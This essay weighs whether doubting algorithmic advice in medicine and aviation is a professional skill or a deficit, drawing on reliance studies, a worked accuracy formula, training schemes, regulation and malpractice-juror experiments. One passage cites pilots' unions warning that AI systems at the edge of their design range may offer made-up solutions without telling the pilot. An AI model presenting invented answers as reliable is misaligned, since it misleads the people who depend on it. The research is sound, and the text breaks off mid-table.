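# Is calibrated scepticism toward algorithmic advice a professional skill or a deficit?

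## Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated scepticism defined

Algorithmic advice is the output of an automated system that recommends, warns or diagnoses but leaves the decision to a person. Clinicians get it from software that reads scans or suggests a diagnosis, and pilots get it from cockpit alerts. Here, *adviser* means any such system, from a simple warning alert to a large language model (a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary prose). Advisers are usually right and sometimes wrong, and people disagree about how professionals should respond. Some consider doubt, in the right cases, part of professional competence. Others point out that people who overrule a better adviser make results worse. A third group thinks the right response depends on the task and on the wider system the person works in.

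A physician reads a case and would diagnose cancer, but the adviser's output is "no cancer". *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a case like this to explain the danger of following wrong advice. The physician defers to the adviser and misses a cancer that she would have found without help. But with the next patient she may face the same disagreement and be the one who is mistaken, and the two cases can look alike when she has to decide.

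Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which a false fire message appeared on the engine display. The pilots could check five other indications of fire before deciding whether to shut the engine down. Virtually all of them shut it down.

### The four outcomes

The advice is right or wrong, and the professional accepts or rejects it.

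| | Professional accepts | Professional rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Over-reliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe single cases here, but some researchers also use them for totals. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts a person as over-relying if they accept 95% of the output of an adviser that is right 90% of the time. These totals can mislead, because someone who over-relies in that sense may still regularly reject advice that is right.

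Aviation research has an older vocabulary that partly overlaps with the table. *Automation bias* is using a machine's output in place of checking the other evidence available. A *commission error* is following wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false message despite normal readings. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a pilot misses a real fire because no message appeared. Omission errors fit the table only if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. It should count for a monitoring system, since the crew acts on the system's silence.

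Commission errors are a narrower class than over-reliance because they involve neglecting contrary evidence. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation that nothing else in the record contradicts has over-relied, but she has not made a commission error.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is something a person holds about an adviser. Reliance is something she does with its advice. The distinction took some time to settle.

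In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways in which people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* was their word for over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* was neglect of automation that could have helped, and they traced it mostly to alarms that go off falsely. (They had a further category, *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it.)

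Seven years later Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, proposed that trust explains a good deal of both misuse and disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." under uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude rests on beliefs about the machine, whereas reliance is behaviour and depends on more than trust. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

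Lee and See drew on earlier work on trust in machines, by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994, for the idea of *calibration*. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is whether a person trusts particular functions and modes or the machine as a whole.

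None of this fully addresses the physician's problem. She could know that her adviser is right nine times in ten, trust it to exactly that degree, and still be unable to tell which advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore judge reliance by how people act on each piece of advice rather than by how much they trust the system. For them, appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. That ability is *discrimination*, which is different from accepting more or less advice overall. *Calibrated scepticism* is doubt that rises and falls with the actual chance that a particular piece of advice is wrong. *Blanket scepticism* is a general tendency to accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong.

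People's beliefs about an AI system only partly predict how they act on its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A questionnaire showing that pilots or doctors "trust" a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they use it. *Algorithm aversion* is also an attitude, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm even when people know the algorithm is more accurate. It can cause under-reliance, but so can an honest mistake about a single case.

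### How studies measure reliance

The simplest measures count how often people agree with the adviser, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did, and in 20 of them the participant decided alone, saw the advice, then decided again.

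The two steps allow a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person starts out wrong and receives right advice, the share in which she switches to it.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person starts out right and receives wrong advice, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

Both measures leave out the cases where person and adviser agreed from the start, which changes the numbers a lot. Suppose an adviser gives right advice on 100 cases. The physician would have got 80 of them right alone, and she switches to the advice on 6 of the other 20. She has accepted right advice 86% of the time, which sounds healthy, but she took it in only 30% of the cases where it could have helped her. Schemmer and colleagues found a similar rate in their own experiment, in which people sorted hotel reviews into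 genuine and fake. Participants who saw plain advice switched to it in about 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer in about 72% of the cases where they should have.

Schoeffer and colleagues note, however, that people using this procedure may anchor on their first answer, and that much real work involves no such answer. For example, a crew may get a fire warning before it has formed a view. The two-step procedure is also a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting advice, so people in these experiments may be more careful than usual. And 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, which is a reason to be cautious about applying their figures to clinicians and pilots.

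### When rejecting advice pays

Suppose the advice is right with probability *p*. The professional accepts right advice with probability *a* and rejects wrong advice with probability *r*. If the choice is two-way (fire or no fire, cancer or no cancer), then rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer, and the professional's accuracy is

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Someone who always follows the adviser scores *p*. Subtract that from the formula and what remains is (1 − *p*)*r* − *p*(1 − *a*): the share of cases the professional rescues, minus the share she spoils. She beats the policy of always following only if the first quantity is larger, which rearranges to

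*r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same condition in terms of counts: correct rejections must outnumber mistaken ones. This is hard to achieve when the adviser is good. Here are three professionals working with an adviser that is right 90% of the time, so the ratio on the left has to exceed 9.

| | *a* | *r* | Wrong advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | Right advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | *r* / (1 − *a*) | Accuracy |
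|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 90.0% |
| Ordinary professional | 0.95 | 0.40 | 40 | 45 | 8 | 89.5% |
| Blanket sceptic | 0.80 | 0.70 | 70 | 180 | 3.5 | 79.0% |
| Better discriminator | 0.98 | 0.60 | 60 | 18 | 30 | 94.2% |

The ordinary professional catches two in five of the adviser's errors and rejects only one in twenty of its correct recommendations. She still comes out slightly behind a person who never thinks about the advice at all, because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice and small slips on it add up. (She may well be far better off than she would be with no adviser. The test compares her only with following it every time.)

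If the ordinary professional becomes warier of all advice, she catches 30 more errors per thousand cases but also overrides 135 more correct recommendations. Signal detection theory measures how well she tells right advice from wrong by converting *a* and *r* into distances in standard deviations on a normal curve and adding them. The ordinary professional scores 1.39 and the blanket sceptic 1.37, so wariness leaves this ability practically unchanged and only makes her readier to reject advice. The better discriminator scores 2.31.

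The overall acceptance rate shows little of this. The ordinary professional accepts 91.5% of the advice and the better discriminator 92.2%, a difference nobody would notice on a ward, yet their accuracy differs by nearly five points. The acceptance rate is informative only at the extreme. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an adviser is 90% accurate, anyone who accepts less than 80% of its advice must do worse than the adviser alone, however well they choose what to reject. The blanket sceptic, who accepts 75%, falls below that threshold.

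The required ratio rises steeply as advisers improve, reaching 99 at *p* = 0.99. The better discriminator, with her ratio of 30, would now score 97.6%, more than a percentage point below what she would score by accepting all the advice. To break even while catching 60% of the errors, she could reject right advice only about six times in a thousand.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them professional dealers or appraisers, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They had advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings, so they would have scored 75% by agreeing every time. To beat that, they had to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right advice. With the plainest display, they accepted right advice 67.8%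 of the time and rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.4 between the two rejection rates and an accuracy of 61.8%. With the richest display, which added explanations and separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, accuracy rose to 66.9%, mostly because participants agreed more often. Their acceptance of right advice rose to 77.4%, but their rejection of wrong advice fell to 35.4%.

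Chance can mislead in a similar way. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who accepts seven of ten recommendations from a 70% accurate adviser, will still be more accurate than the adviser about 18% of the time.

Whether a professional can pass the test depends on the adviser's errors and on her own skill, which both affect *r*. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could pick up, from systematic ones. If all the adviser's errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average, without deliberating over each case. Discrimination requires *complementary errors*, meaning that the person and the machine err on different cases, so each can catch the other's mistakes. A physician who tends to err on the same scans as the software will have a low *r* however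 suspicious she is. Discrimination also requires a professional who can still do the task. *Deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of an aid, would lower *r* over the years even if the adviser stayed the same. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) lists deskilling with over-reliance and disuse among the failures of clinical AI in use.

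Assuming that there are only two possible answers overstates how well the professional does. With a dozen possible diagnoses, she can reject a wrong one and still not find the right one. If she finds the right answer in only half the cases where she correctly rejects the advice, her effective *r* and her ratio both halve.

### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which in medicine and aviation they rarely are. Suppose accepting wrong advice is *K* times as costly as rejecting right advice. Each rescue is then worth *K* spoiled cases, and the test becomes

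*r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / ((1 − *p*)*K*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *K* = 10, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.9, and all three professionals in the table meet it. The blanket sceptic also overtakes the ordinary professional once *K* exceeds 4.5, and the better discriminator once *K* exceeds about 16. So blanket scepticism is a poor policy for accuracy but can be sensible where a missed error kills somebody and a needless check takes ten minutes.

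*K* also depends on what the advice is. If the adviser's output is "no cancer", wrongly accepting it means a missed tumour and wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary biopsy, so *K* is large. If the output is "cancer", the harms are reversed and *K* is a small fraction. The probability *p* also varies with the advice. Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the hazard is. A fire detector might catch 99% of fires and raise a false alarm on 1% of flights without one, on an aircraft where one flight in a thousand has a fire. It would be 99% accurate overall and almost never wrong when silent, but only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

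A pilot with calibrated scepticism would believe that such an alarm is probably false. Without better evidence, he should still act on it if ignoring a fire would be more than about ten times as bad as a needless shutdown.

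## The case that scepticism toward machine advice is a professional competence

People who regard scepticism as a professional competence seldom call it scepticism. Doctors who teach it talk about critical thinking and verification, and pilots' organisations talk about calibrated trust. They agree that judging a particular piece of machine advice is a skill closely related to the rest of the job, and that an employer or examiner may fairly ask it of anyone in the profession.

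### In medicine and on the flight deck

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) write that handing rote tasks to a large language model frees a trainee's attention for harder ones, but handing over her clinical reasoning may lead to automation bias and deskilling. They also describe *never-skilling*, which is failing to develop an ability in the first place, and *mis-skilling*, which is learning the model's mistakes as good practice. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

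On one account, a clinician who is unsure about an AI recommendation is in much the same position as one who meets an unfamiliar illness, because both need to leave the routine and work the problem out. On this view, scepticism is part of practising medicine and more than a computing skill that doctors happen to need.

Their teaching method, DEFT-AI, extends an older scheme for supervising trainees whose letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review on HealthManagement.org, gives the steps:

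1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks how the learner put the case together and arrived at her list of possible diagnoses. Then come questions about the AI: which tool, what prompts, how she tested the answer, and whether it added to her own reasoning or replaced it.
2. **Evidence.** The learner gives the evidence for and against her conclusion and explains what she knows of the tool's limits. The supervisor may ask her to present a case without AI, to see whether she can.
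3. **Feedback.** The learner names what she missed, in the medicine and in her use of the tool, and the supervisor responds to that.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor recommends further practice and a way of dividing the work. For risky or uncertain tasks this is the "centaur" style, in which the clinician delegates some parts and keeps the critical decisions. For well-defined, low-risk tasks it can be the "cyborg" style, in which she works back and forth with the AI throughout.

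The steps follow the principle "verify and trust", in that order. When a tool gives a judgement that the user cannot trace, she should pause and compare the output with guidelines, research and what she knows of the patient. Abdulnour and his co-authors direct her to the individual output because most teachers and learners cannot fully evaluate the tool itself.

Medical schools have begun to use the method. The University of British Columbia's Faculty of Medicine gives its students a DEFT-AI checklist (UBC Faculty of Medicine, 2026). It begins with the student's own list of diagnoses "before AI" and includes the question of whether she could defend her conclusion aloud to her supervisor. *From authoring to editing* applies the same scheme to clinical notes that software drafts from a recorded consultation. It proposes exercises in which students check such a note for errors, omissions and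 invented details after a simulated consultation, and teachers grade the result as they would any other clinical skill.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, propose three tiers of skill for clinicians who use language models. Checking output is in the first tier, the only one they intend for the whole clinical workforce. To pass, a clinician might have to find and correct an invented reference or a wrong dose in a draft by comparing it with the patient's laboratory data and trusted guidelines. The second tier, for a smaller group of "superusers", includes reading a system's error rates and judging whether it misses too many cases in some group of patients.

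That division is awkward for the view they are defending. A clinician with only first-tier skills would know how to check a draft, but not how often drafts go wrong or for which patients, so she could not calibrate her doubt. She would have to check everything equally hard or choose by feel. Cao and colleagues accept that the framework still needs testing at several centres, and that good examination results would not by themselves mean better outcomes for patients. (Whether training of this kind works is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

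*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), gives less detail on method than the medical proposals but is firmer about pilots' authority. The two bodies ask for calibrated trust and treat both distrust and overtrust as mistakes. They say pilots should understand how a system works and where its limits are, and should challenge its output when necessary. The system should offer options with a level of confidence attached, never a fixed outcome. The pilot chooses among them or rejects them all, and can override any automation that acts on the AI's output.

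ECA and IFALPA also object to regulators' efforts to build trust in AI for its own sake, because they think trust should come from certification, transparency and training. Both organisations represent pilots, whose authority and jobs are at stake. Neither they nor the medical authors give figures on how often a professional's override is right. The view therefore relies heavily on three arguments for why a professional's doubt should be valuable.

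### Facts the adviser lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to override a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts, with high probability, that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be foolish to stay with the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it. Professionals often know facts that a formula leaves out. A nurse, for example, may have watched a patient fail to swallow the tablets that the record lists as taken.

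Meehl accepted that clinicians should override a formula in cases like the broken leg, but he opposed doing so casually. He worried that they see such exceptions too often, and the record of statistical prediction, which is the main evidence for the opposing view, supported that worry.

The earlier test for when rejecting advice improves accuracy also shows how informative a private fact has to be. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a professional who rejects advice only when she notices a particular fact needs that fact to be more than nine times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A real broken leg meets this standard easily. But suppose the fact is a feeling that the patient looks worse than expected from the numbers, and she has it in 40% of cases where the advice is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. Although the feeling is informative, overriding the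 advice whenever she has it would correct 40 errors and introduce 90 in a thousand cases, lowering her accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Real broken-leg cases are rare. If a decisive fact of this kind appears in three of every hundred cases where the advice is wrong, and never where it is right, acting on it raises accuracy from 90% to 90.3%. So the argument establishes that a professional should sometimes override a better adviser, but only in a small number of cases, and only when she can name the fact that justifies it.

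Even a vague feeling that the advice is wrong is still worth acting on where accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Professionals can also usually do something other than accept or override the advice. A clinician who thinks a patient looks sicker than the blood test indicates can repeat the test. "Verify and trust" is a better rule than "override when in doubt" because a weak signal that would not justify rejecting the advice may well justify a quick check.

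It also matters whether a physician can tell what information the adviser has. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an out-of-date diagnosis. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the AMA's further point that the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. If so, she may know the very fact that the system lacks without realising that the system lacks it.

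### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and fragments tore through the left wing. The aircraft's monitoring system, which lists faults and displays a procedure for each, produced a very long series of messages. The crew spent most of an hour working through them.

The crew followed most of the procedures but did not carry out some of those for fuel. Fuel leaking from the damaged wing had put the aircraft out of balance, and the computer-generated remedy was to move fuel from one side to the other. One of the pilots had gone back into the cabin and looked at the wing. The crew could not be sure that the fuel system was still intact, and a transfer might have fed the leak, so they left the fuel where it was. They landed back at Singapore with nobody hurt.

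This case closely resembles Meehl's example. The procedure depended on working pipes and valves, and the crew had evidence that they might not be working. The crew doubted this procedure but did not start ignoring the monitor in general. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator trials also had contrary evidence available.

Still, this is one flight, famous partly because it ended well, and nobody knows what the transfers would have done. The crew was also unusual in having five pilots on the flight deck, including three captains, two of whom were there to carry out checks. They had time, too, since the aircraft stayed in the air for nearly two hours. A crew of two with a fire warning on take-off has neither advantage. The flight shows that professionals can do what the competence view requires, but not how often they do it.

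### Unfamiliar conditions

Qantas 32 also illustrates the broader argument that machine advisers fail when conditions differ from those their makers planned for. Engineers call the planned range of conditions the *operational design domain*. ECA and IFALPA warn that at the edge of this range, an AI system may stop responding or, worse, offer made-up solutions without making that clear to the pilot. They argue that experienced pilots can improvise in these conditions.

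Language models make it harder to tell where advice stops being reliable. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that it typically phrases them as confident recommendations whatever its internal uncertainty. Its performance probably also varies by field, so it might do better on gut disease than on neurological complaints. A doctor who has only seen it do well on gut disease would have little warning of this. Her trust would need to vary by field with the model's performance, a property Lee and See call specificity.

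It is hard to dispute that systems do worse outside their design conditions, but it is doubtful that the individual professional will notice when she is outside them. Sometimes the signs are obvious, as when an engine has exploded, but often there is nothing to see. Cao and colleagues describe an invented but realistic case in which a hospital changes the template for its clinical notes, and the accuracy of an AI system that writes discharge summaries drops below its 95% threshold. A monitoring dashboard detects the drop, and the director of informatics restores the earlier version without any doctor at the bedside being involved.

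If the summaries' accuracy fell from 96% to 92%, a doctor who read 25 a week would see two bad ones on average instead of one. She couldn't distinguish that from an ordinary bad week, but the hospital, with thousands of summaries, could detect it in days. For slow or hidden changes like this, the competence belongs to whoever monitors accuracy across all the summaries.

A second difficulty is that people also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. A clinician's judgement comes from the cases she has seen, just as the software's output comes from its data, so both may get a strange case wrong. Holders of the competence view reply that she can at least recognise that she doesn't understand the case, ask a colleague and gather more evidence. That is fair, provided she has kept her own skills. Cao and colleagues want hospitals to run simulations with the automation switched off, because falling back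 on manual work requires people who can still do it.

### Answering for the decision

The remaining argument is about accountability, and it applies even if the professional is no more accurate than the machine. Someone has to answer for a decision, to the patient or to an investigator, and that person can do so only if she can give her reasons for it, beyond the fact that the software recommended it.

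Regulators have written this into their rules. In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of the bodies that license American doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision if it turns out badly. The reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care.

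FSMB warns that doctors who underrate AI may deny patients its benefits, and that those who rely on it too much risk misdiagnosis and the loss of their own skills. But doctors are expected to justify in writing any departure from the advice, while those who follow it need only be ready to supply a written justification. On a busy ward, this difference gives doctors a small but constant incentive to accept the advice.

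Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and can disregard or override the output. The Act has no matching clause about rejecting good advice. It also places the duty first on the maker, whose system and instructions must make this awareness possible, rather than relying on users to be conscientious.

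These requirements do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the human-oversight duties. Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules have until August 2028, and in the Act as first passed these products included medical devices. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

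A duty to give reasons rules out unthinking acceptance, even where unthinking acceptance would produce slightly better results. The ordinary professional in the earlier table would make five fewer correct decisions in a thousand by following this duty. FSMB treats failure to apply human judgement to any AI output as a violation of professional duties. That position can be defended, because reasons let a patient object and let a colleague find the mistake and correct it next time.

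Yet "this tool is right more often than I am on scans like this one" is also a reason, and often a good one, though it is unclear whether it would satisfy the FSMB. Even for "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, the FSMB's policy requires the physician to give a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at its output and to explain why following it meets the standard of care. A track record helps only with the second requirement. With a large language model, her interpretation would mostly be a guess, and people can produce a plausible guess as easily for wrong advice as for right advice. Having to explain makes her think about each case, which has some value, but it does not ensure that her reasons help her tell good advice from bad.

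ECA and IFALPA argue that as long as pilots remain accountable for outcomes, they must have matching control over the system and understanding of it. They add that sharing decisions with an AI could blur who is liable, and might push people to avoid liability instead of seeking the best outcome. American medicine already has a similar problem.

### What jurors make of disagreement

If professionals have a duty to doubt machine advice because they are answerable for their decisions, then holding them to account should reward good doubt. An experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggests otherwise. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist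 had used AI, whether the AI had found what the radiologist missed, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was as follows.

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
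| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, and jurors saw its rate of missed abnormalities | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The result was similar in the chest case, a missed lung cancer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 78.7% of jurors ruled against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, again a higher share than when the AI agreed with her. Telling jurors about the AI's errors reduced the share who ruled against her. Bernstein's explanation is that many people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

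In both cases the radiologist had missed something and the AI's warning was correct, so the jurors were arguably reasonable to hold it against her that she rejected the warning. But when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, no patient is injured, so the case never reaches a jury and she gets no credit. Only her mistaken rejections end up in court, where the AI's disagreement counts against her.

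This changes her incentives. Suppose half of a tool's positive findings are right, and missing a bleed is 20 times as bad for the patient as a needless follow-up scan. Then dismissing findings helps patients only if she dismisses false ones more than 20 times as readily as true ones. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a miss 200 times as bad for *her*, dismissing findings serves her own interests only if that ratio is above 200, so she will order nearly every scan. Bernstein's concern is this kind of "defensive medicine", which adds costs and makes patients anxious.

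The jurors read hypothetical cases rather than sitting through a trial, and courts have set few precedents so far. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected AI advice about treatment. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, they concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Disagreeing with AI adds to a doctor's legal risk, while agreeing seems to offer some protection.

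In later work, Bernstein's group found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, although, as Bettelheim notes, whether doctors can find the time is an open question. The finding would favour the scepticism that Abdulnour and his co-authors teach over a readiness to overrule the AI.

The AMA wants to change who is liable for harm caused by clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a framework the AMA issued in October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In November, according to Bettelheim, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants manufacturers and vendors to be held responsible for such harm, along with hospitals or insurers that require the product's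 use. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The grievance has a real basis. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But a liability shield for doctors who use a product as intended would most naturally protect those who follow wrong advice. It is much less clear that it would protect a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the software. If it did not, following the software would become legally safer still, and doctors would have less legal reason to question its recommendations.

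Demanding performance data has no such drawback. In Bernstein's experiment, jurors who knew the AI's error rate treated radiologists more leniently, and a radiologist needs the same figure to decide how carefully to check the AI's findings.

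## The case that it is a deficit

A professional who overrules a better adviser usually makes the result worse, and her patients or passengers suffer for it. People who regard doubt as a deficit think this happens far more often than professionals realise. Their evidence starts with the book that gave the broken-leg example.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954 Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. In *clinical* prediction an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in *statistical* prediction a fixed rule combines them, sometimes just by adding up scores. In practically every study the rule did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the rules were crude.

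Later reviews covered many more studies and reached the same conclusion. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (*Science*, 1989), drew on nearly 100. In 2000 a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 63 studies, roughly as accurate in 65, and clearly less accurate in eight. Chance may explain some of those eight results, but the clinicians in those studies also tended to have information that the rule lacked, as in Meehl's example.

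Most of these studies compare experts' judgments with a rule's. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a different test, a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov that gave clinicians a rule's answer and let them change it. The clinicians used test scores to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disorder.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 83% |
| Experienced clinicians alone | 58% |
| Experienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer | 75% |
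| Less experienced clinicians alone | 63% |
| Less experienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer | 68% |

The rule helped both groups, but neither matched its accuracy. The experienced clinicians were eight percentage points less accurate than the rule, so for every 100 patients they must have introduced eight more errors than they corrected. For example, if they corrected 5 of the rule's 17 mistakes, they also overturned 13 of its correct answers.

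Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule see too many exceptions. One reason is that every patient is unusual in some way, so a clinician looking for grounds to depart from the rule will find some. Clinicians also seldom learn when an override was wrong. If a clinician admits a patient whom the rule would have sent home, nobody finds out how the patient would have done at home.

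Experts are also inconsistent. An expert may judge the same case differently on Monday and Friday, whereas a rule always gives the same answer. Researchers have built formulas that imitate an expert's past judgements, and these often predict better than the expert, because they keep her general policy and drop the variation. Overrides that come from this variation are no more likely when the advice is wrong than when it is right. With a rule that is right 83% of the time, such overrides spoil about five correct answers for each mistake they fix.

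This leaves some room for the competence view. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that clinicians who overrode a rule less often might do better than the rule, but said nobody had properly tested this.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some overrides come from algorithm aversion, a term that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in a 2015 paper. In some of their experiments, people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

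Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it over a person, even if they had just seen it do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This is worrying for anyone who uses an algorithm every day. A doctor who gets 25 recommendations a day from a system that is right 90% of the time could see two or three errors in that day, and might come to trust the system less than a colleague who errs more often.

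Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things like a person's weight from a photograph, and relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with other people's judgement. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between it and their own estimate.

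In Logg's experiments, people who made forecasts for a living, in national security, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Something similar may happen in radiology. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study in which an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, yet showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. He attributed this to the radiologists giving the output too little weight.

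### The argument about AI in medicine

The most prominent recent version of the deficit argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. The essay partly responds to the physician Robert Wachter, who predicts that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

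Emanuel and his co-authors claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly while doctors risk losing skills. They also claim that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than people and AI together. A doctor correcting the AI would therefore probably add more errors than she removed.

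Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the main comparisons they cite.

| Task and system | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint (Google's AMIE) | 97% rated favourably | 50% |
| Reviewing symptoms across the body (AMIE) | 88% | 35% |
| Taking a medical history (AMIE) | 85% | 50% |
| Naming the right diagnosis first in complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
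| Median time to the best insulin dose (a voice-based system) | 15 days | more than 56 days |

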